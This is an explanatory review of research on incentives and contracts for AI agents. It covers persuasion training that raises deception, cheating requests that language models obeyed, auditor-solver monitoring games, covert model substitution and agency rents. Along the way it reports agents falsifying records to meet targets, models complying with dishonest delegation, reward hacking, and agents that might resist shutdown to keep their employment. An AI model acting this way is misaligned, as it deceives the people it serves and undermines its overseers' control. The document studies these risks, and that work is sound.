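
### Training models to win customers and votes

A company that can retrain its model can reward it directly for sales instead of asking it to make them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

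For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model to imitate the message the majority chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the comments, so that it could learn what people liked about a message.

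The table shows results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50%. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged for misrepresenting the product (for customers) or spreading disinformation (for voters and social media users).

| Model and audience | Gain in win rate | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
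|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, customers | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, customers | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, voters | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, voters | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media users | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media users | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both models and both training methods, harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's two results for disinformation on social media. Most increases were small in absolute terms. The largest relative increase, 189% for Qwen's social media disinformation, amounted to about three more flagged posts in every hundred.

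The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off look simpler than it is because they combine results from different training methods and models. Its summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised deception by 5.7%, while the other raised sales by 5.9 points and deception by 14.0%. The summary's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism.

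The results don't show that deception wins customers. Qwen made false product claims more often with almost no gain in sales, and Llama attracted more social media users while spreading less disinformation. Some of the change in behaviour could be a side effect of any further training. Training a model on randomly chosen messages for comparison would help to test this.

The gain in sales seems real. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama model's version to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 cases, very close to the result with simulated customers. The training made only one pass over the data. A company that kept optimising for sales could change the model much more, and the earlier experiments on overoptimisation give a reason to expect the harm to grow.

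### Why a model can ignore a tip but pursue a target

Some users promise a model money for a good answer. One prompt in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) ends with "I'm going to tip $100 for a perfect response!", and others promise between $1 and $1,000. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tested threats and promised tips in 2025 and found they had little effect on average performance.

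The tipping experiments measured how well models answer questions, while the experiments in which agents falsified medical records to meet a quota measured whether they break rules. This partly explains the different results. A model that already answers a question as well as it can won't answer better for a tip, even if the tip motivates it. But an agent can usually break a rule without any extra ability, just by choosing differently.

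But tips also seem to be a weak motive for breaking rules. In Kawarada and colleagues' business dilemmas, a personal bonus made people break company rules more often but did not have this effect on the language models. A model can't spend money and has no reason to expect to be paid, so m is probably close to zero. If so, m·P stays close to zero whether the tip is $1 or $1,000.

A target changes T instead, because it defines what counts as completing the task. Developers train models extensively to complete tasks, so a model can give a target a lot of weight even without self-interest. The clinical trial agent had nothing to gain from inviting 50 patients, but its instructions made 30 invitations look like a failure.

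The stakes in a prompt can matter for the same reason. A warning that a trial may be cancelled describes a loss for the principal, so the agent can infer how much the principal wants the result. A tip describes a gain for the agent, which is much less useful for deciding what to do. This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiments used different models and tasks. A better test would add a tip to some copies of a scenario and a consequence for the company to others, then compare how often agents break the rules.

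### People who set goals instead of rules

In the vending simulations, the agent was told to make a profit and left to choose its methods. People may prefer to give instructions this way when the profitable method is dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a common cheating experiment. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and reported each result, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6.

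Some participants reported their own rolls, while others delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways. Those who delegated could state which number to report for each possible roll, choose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, or set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Two studies with about 1,400 participants in total had almost the same results.

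| How the participant reported | Participants who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to the moral discomfort of cheating. People who write a rule to report every 1 as a 6 can't avoid knowing that they are asking for a lie, whereas turning a dial towards profit lets them ask for much the same thing without having to describe it. Their preference for honesty therefore restrains them less when they only have to name a goal.

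The exact percentages depend on the choices that each method offered. Only one of the dial's seven positions stands for complete accuracy, so a participant who chose a position without much thought would probably not count as honest. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting participants into groups, and when the ends of the dial had different labels.

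In a further study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, both for another person and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants didn't ask for more cheating from machines than from people. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. But many of the human agents reported honestly, even though refusing lost them money.

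Köbis and colleagues found a similar gap in a tax experiment, in which participants had to declare their earnings and pay 35% of them to the Red Cross. Across the two experiments, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. The language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll experiment and 60% in the tax experiment.

All four models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. But the two studies' results aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark's instructions included ethical rules that conflicted with the target, while Köbis and colleagues relayed requests to cheat without adding such rules.

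When the researchers added a warning, its wording and position mattered. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating more than a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. A company would have to write such a ban for each task and know in advance how an agent might cheat. A principal who chose a vague goal to avoid asking for dishonesty has little reason to write one.

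## Contracts designed for AI agents

A company that rents an AI agent can influence how it behaves by rewording its instructions or banning particular acts. Economists would usually change the reward instead, with a contract under which the agent does well when the company does. They developed that advice for people, and researchers disagree about how much of it applies to AI.

### Whether incentives can work on an AI agent

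People have desires of their own, so an employee may want something different from the employer even when both know exactly what the employer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an artificial agent's misalignment, by contrast, comes entirely from what the designer failed to specify, because a designer who could write down the correct reward could program it in. In their model, a robot receives the same reward as the human it helps but doesn't know at first what that reward is. The robot gains by learning what the human wants and the human gains by teaching it, so neither needs a payment to cooperate.

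Experiments with language models suggest that misalignment depends on more than the reward. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model during training that cheating was allowed, it went on cheating but became far less misaligned in other ways than a model trained without this permission. The reward favoured cheating in both cases, so the same reward can produce models with different dispositions. Because that reward was flawed, the experiment doesn't show that a correct one would fail.

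These dispositions also seem fairly stable. In the workplace benchmark by Li and colleagues, the best and worst models were the same under both wordings of the target. A company choosing between models is therefore, to some extent, choosing between dispositions.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, objects that incentives such as profit shares and penalties rely on the agent's self-interest, which an AI agent arguably lacks. Developers might be able to build self-interest in, but Kolt warns that this could make the alignment problem worse, because an agent that cares about its own money has a conflict of interest whenever it works for someone else. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, as when a customer service agent gets a company's policy wrong, and that a bonus can't fix such failures.

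The claim about self-interest fits the finding that promised tips and bonuses had little effect on language models. The point about competence fits later evidence less well, since the agents in Li and colleagues' benchmark usually seemed to know they were breaking a rule.

A promise of money matters a great deal to the company that runs a model, even if it has no effect on the model itself. Developers can also set rewards that change the model during training, and users can give a deployed agent more or fewer resources depending on its record. Researchers have designed contracts for all three situations.

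### Paying the company that runs the model

Many AI companies charge a fixed price per token, which is a word or part of a word. The customer can read the answer but can't see which model wrote it. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) points out that this gives the provider a reason to secretly use a cheaper model. For example, a hospital might pay for the best model to summarise medical notes, while the provider sends some of the notes to a weaker one. The hospital would probably put any poor summaries down to chance.

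Their solution is to pay for results. Suppose a piece of code either passes its tests or fails, and the provider receives t for each pass. The strong model passes with probability p_H and costs the provider c_H per task, while the cheap model passes with probability p_L and costs c_L. The provider uses the strong model if

t·p_H − c_H ≥ t·p_L − c_L, or t ≥ (c_H − c_L)/(p_H − p_L).

In the table, the strong model passes 80% of the time and costs 10 cents, and the cheap one costs 2 cents.

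| Cheap model's pass rate | Payment per pass | Average payment per task | Provider's profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.20 | $0.16 | $0.06 |
| 60% | $0.40 | $0.32 | $0.22 |
| 70% | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.54 |

When the two models are closer in quality, the results reveal less about which one the provider used, and the customer has to pay more. Saig and colleagues found this pattern in data on three versions of the coding model CodeLlama. An easier set of programming problems required higher payments than a harder set because the largest model had less of an advantage on the easier problems.

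They also prove that the best contract works like the best statistical test for telling whether the expensive model produced the result. A customer who doesn't know the provider's costs can use an upper limit on c_H − c_L in the formula instead of the true difference. In their calculations for coding tasks, this raised the payments by about 15%.

If answers are scored from 1 to 10 instead of pass or fail, the contract with the lowest average payment pays only for the highest-quality answers. When costs are uncertain, this contract pays an estimated $4.82 per million tokens on average, but could pay as much as $12.20. A contract with three levels (nothing for poor answers, a base payment for ordinary ones and extra for exceptional ones) averaged $5.48 and never paid more than $6.63. A provider that dislikes risk would probably prefer the three-level contract. But the scores came from GPT-4,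 and the contract model assumes that the provider can't tune its answers to raise its scores.

More accurate evaluation reduces these payments, but evaluation costs money too. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts in which the customer runs a cheap check first and pays for a closer inspection only after certain results. One of its case studies used 805 questions and three OpenAI models. The cheap check was whether an answer had more than 250 characters, and the inspection compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

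Under the best contract, the customer inspects only short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins the comparison. The customer pays $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. If a winning answer is worth $2 to the customer, this contract leaves the customer with about $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best contract without a second step. Length is informative because GPT-4o mini, the cheapest of the three models, tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o, the most expensive. But the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a provider tells the cheap model to be brief.

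In a second case study, on code, the best policy depended on the price of running tests. When the price was low, the best policy was to run more tests if the first few had all passed. At higher prices, it was to run more only if the first few had all failed, and at still higher prices, to run no more at all.

In theory, the customer could save more by inspecting at random. If they inspected one short answer in a hundred and paid $47, instead of inspecting every one and paying $0.47, the provider's average pay would stay the same and the inspection bill would fall by 99%. But the same logic would allow the customer to inspect only one in a million, which no real provider would accept. Mirrlees's contracts with rare but severe penalties had the same problem. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues avoid it by assuming either that the customer can't commit to an inspection rate in advance or that an inspection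 can only reduce the payment.

### Paying for longer answers

Charging per token also rewards a provider for doing more computation than the customer needs. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a provider charges 25% more than its costs. Answering with little computation costs the provider $0.25 and gives 70% accuracy, while using a lot costs $1 and gives 90%. The customer values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, so the extra accuracy is worth $0.40 but costs $0.75 to produce. The provider still chooses the expensive option because it raises profit from about $0.06 to $0.25, and the customer stays because the only rival is even worse value. In the paper's experiments, the market was up to 19% inefficient by a standard measure.

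One proposal is an auction in which providers bid a price and a quality, and the customer pays the winner according to how much more value it offers than the runner-up. Suppose the rival in the example bids at cost, which makes its best offer worth $0.50 to the customer. The winner would then earn $0.65 in the cheap mode and $0.30 in the expensive one, so it would choose the cheap mode. The total gain rises from $0.80 to $1.15, although the customer's part falls from $0.55 to $0.50. The customer must also be able to check the promised quality.

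Some providers may already be padding their answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 15 real AI services and flagged 7 for behaviour consistent with padding. This doesn't prove that the providers meant to overcharge, because the audit's definition of padding also includes undisclosed changes meant to improve the answers.

A provider could also report more tokens than it used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the character removes the incentive to do so. Customers can count characters themselves, though a provider would still earn more from a longer answer. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a trusted auditor who receives information about how the provider generates its text. Under certain conditions, the auditor's statistical test eventually detects any provider that misreports and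 is unlikely to flag an honest one.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

A developer can also have a second AI model do the checking, but then that model needs incentives too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the expected punishment.

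In the model, a solver gives an honest or a misleading answer, and an auditor decides whether to check it. The solver gains an extra Ω from a misleading answer but loses D if the auditor checks it. The auditor gains R for catching a misleading answer and loses F for checking an honest one. Every check also reduces the auditor's payoff by K.

1. If the auditor checks with probability q, a misleading answer gains the solver Ω and costs it q·D on average. The two are equal at q = Ω/D.
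2. If the solver is honest with probability p, a check brings the auditor (1 − p)·R − p·F − K on average. This is zero at p = (R − K)/(R + F).

With Ω = 0.5, D = 2, R = 1, F = 0.5 and K = 0.1, the auditor checks 25% of answers and the solver is honest 60% of the time, and neither can gain by changing its behaviour. Doubling the solver's punishment D leaves honesty at 60%, because the auditor halves its checks to 12.5%, which cancels the effect. In this model, the developer makes the solver more honest by raising the auditor's reward R. Increasing R from 1 to 4 raises honesty to 87%.

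Two models in training may never settle at this point, since each keeps adjusting to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. They tested this on a coding model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained separately for the two roles. The solver writes code or declines to answer, and the auditor can write a test that should fail if the code has a bug.

A controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models with it for a while, and then scores their behaviour on a scale that represents what the developer wants. Correct code that the auditor does not flag scores 1, a caught bug scores 0.5, declining to answer scores 0.1, a false alarm scores −0.3 and a missed bug scores −1. The controller then favours the sets that have led to high scores but occasionally tries others.

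At the start, 61.9% of the solver's responses were wrong code. With changing rewards, this fell to 28.6%, while two versions with fixed rewards and one without a trained auditor all ended at about 60%. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong code 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the model trained with a simple fixed reward. But it also declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems than that model, and it scored lower on the developer's scale than the original model.

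Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so luck may explain some of the difference. They also assume that earlier training has taught models to gain from persuasive errors, which the experiment doesn't test. A small coding model may write wrong code just because the problem is too hard for it, as Kolt's point about competence suggests.

### Employment terms for a personal agent

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* applies the terms of a job to a personal agent that keeps its memory, accounts and duties for months. A good record can earn the agent more computing time or wider permissions. Permissions widen from reading files to spending money or signing contracts, and the agent loses some after a verified incident.

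The framework counts a contract term as an incentive only if the user can set it, it depends on checked results, and it changes what the agent can do or gain. A budget that the agent has no way to spend fails the last condition. To find out whether a term has any effect, the framework calculates its elasticity:

elasticity = % change in return on investment / % change in the term.

An elasticity of 0.5 means that raising a contract term by 10% raises the return by 5%. In a simulation, the agent's level of authority had an elasticity of 0.53 when the user raised it and 1.03 when the user cut it. Increasing thinking time had an elasticity of −0.30, because the extra time cost more than it brought in. The elasticities of the bonus and the base salary were close to zero.

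This measure doesn't isolate motivation, because the return can change even if the agent tries as hard as before. An agent that loses permission to send emails will complete fewer tasks however hard it tries. The simulated agents also follow an effort formula chosen for the paper, so their elasticities aren't evidence of how real models would respond.

A further experiment used two real models and 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and finding answers in documents. Telling the smaller model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success had no detectable effect on its success rate, which was 86.7% with this message and 90% without it (p = 0.62).

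Success rose to 100% when the more valuable tasks went to a stronger model with more thinking time and every failed task got a second attempt. This cost 4.8 times as much, so by the paper's calculation it would have been worth the extra cost only if the cheaper arrangement had succeeded less than 21% of the time (1/4.8).

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would respond to real pay, since the bonus was only described, not paid. Giving a task to a stronger model is closer to hiring someone else than to motivating the same agent. The smaller model already solved three of the four kinds of task every time, which left little room for a bonus to help.

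As the paper acknowledges, future agents that did respond to such terms could also be harder for the user to shut down, because an agent that benefits from continued employment may learn to protect it. This is close to the conflict of interest that Kolt warns about.

### When to delegate to a partly aligned agent

Before choosing a contract, the principal has to decide whether to delegate the decision at all. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) showed that giving an agent authority encourages it to gather information but reduces the principal's control. Wouter Dessein (2002) found that delegating to a biased expert is better than asking the expert for advice when the bias is small relative to the principal's uncertainty, because a biased expert slants the advice.

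These models assume that the principal knows how biased the agent is. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, the principal is unsure about the agent's values (alignment), the quality of its beliefs (accuracy) and the options open to it (reach). The paper proves that handing over every possible decision makes sense only if the principal, on learning the agent's beliefs and values, would come to agree with the agent's preferences, but that handing over one kind of decision can make sense with much less alignment.

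Suppose a company wants an AI agent to accept or reject orders. Half of the orders are large and will each earn or lose 100, and the rest are small and will each earn or lose 20. Gains and losses are equally likely. Agent A's only objective is profit, and it judges 70% of orders correctly. Agent B judges 90% correctly, but its objective also includes making sales, so it values every accepted order at 40 more than the company does.

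When B believes that a large order is bad, it expects a loss of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, which is more than the 40 it gains from making a sale, so it rejects the order. The expected loss on a small order that looks bad is only 16, so B accepts every small order, whether it looks good or bad. The table shows the average profit per order.

| Who decides | Large orders | Small orders | All orders |
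|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Agent B | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| B for large orders, A for small ones | 40 | 4 | 22 |

If the company has to choose one agent, it should choose B, although B is less aligned. Suppose the company is unsure whether B's bias is 40 or 100. With a bias of 100, B would accept every order and make no profit on average. B is still the better choice as long as the probability of a bias of 100 is below 40%.

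Reach can change the answer in either direction. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, but Alice can choose from three gambles and Bob from five. The two extra gambles raise the average payoff from 0.67 to 1.9. But an agent that could empty the company's bank account would also have more reach, and the company would have to weigh that risk against B's better judgement.

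### How much an agent can keep for itself

In the coding example, a provider whose cheap model succeeded 60% of the time had to earn a profit of 22 cents per task before it would use the strong model. Economists call this an agency rent, the surplus an agent keeps because it is hard to monitor. The size of such rents became part of a dispute about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems may pursue what people can measure at the expense of what they can't, and that training may produce systems that seek influence. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this was an agency problem, and that only enormous agency rents would produce a catastrophe. He saw no reason in economic research to expect such rents merely because agents are much smarter than their principals. People already hire lawyers and doctors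 who know far more than they do, usually without ruinous losses.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson assessed the argument and concluded that Christiano's scenario doesn't require enormous rents, because the largest losses fall outside the relationship between one principal and one agent. For example, each company's AI might serve that company well while the AIs' combined effect harmed everyone else. We can't estimate the likelihood of such harm from models of agency rents.

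Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a very capable system does something disastrous that its principal never thought of. Economists rarely model principals who are unaware of some of the agent's options. Carroll's work on share contracts allows for unknown options, but its guarantee fails if the agent can destroy something that the harvest doesn't measure. Carlier and Davidson added that agency models usually assume enforceable contracts and agents who work for pay. They therefore found little evidence for or against either scenario, though they thought new models could help estimate how large AI agents' rents might become.

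A small calculation suggests that the kind of intelligence matters. Suppose honest work costs an agent 1 and succeeds 90% of the time, and an agent that does no work can still appear to succeed with probability z. The principal has to offer a bonus of at least 1/(0.9 − z) for honest work to be worthwhile, which leaves the agent with a rent of

z/(0.9 − z).

The rent falls if the agent gets better at the work itself, which raises the 0.9, but grows if the agent gets better at faking success, which raises z. If z goes from 0.3 to 0.8, the rent grows from 0.5 to 8. A principal who would rather do without the work than pay this much can stop using the agent. This limits the rent only if the principal notices the bad bargain and can still switch the agent off.
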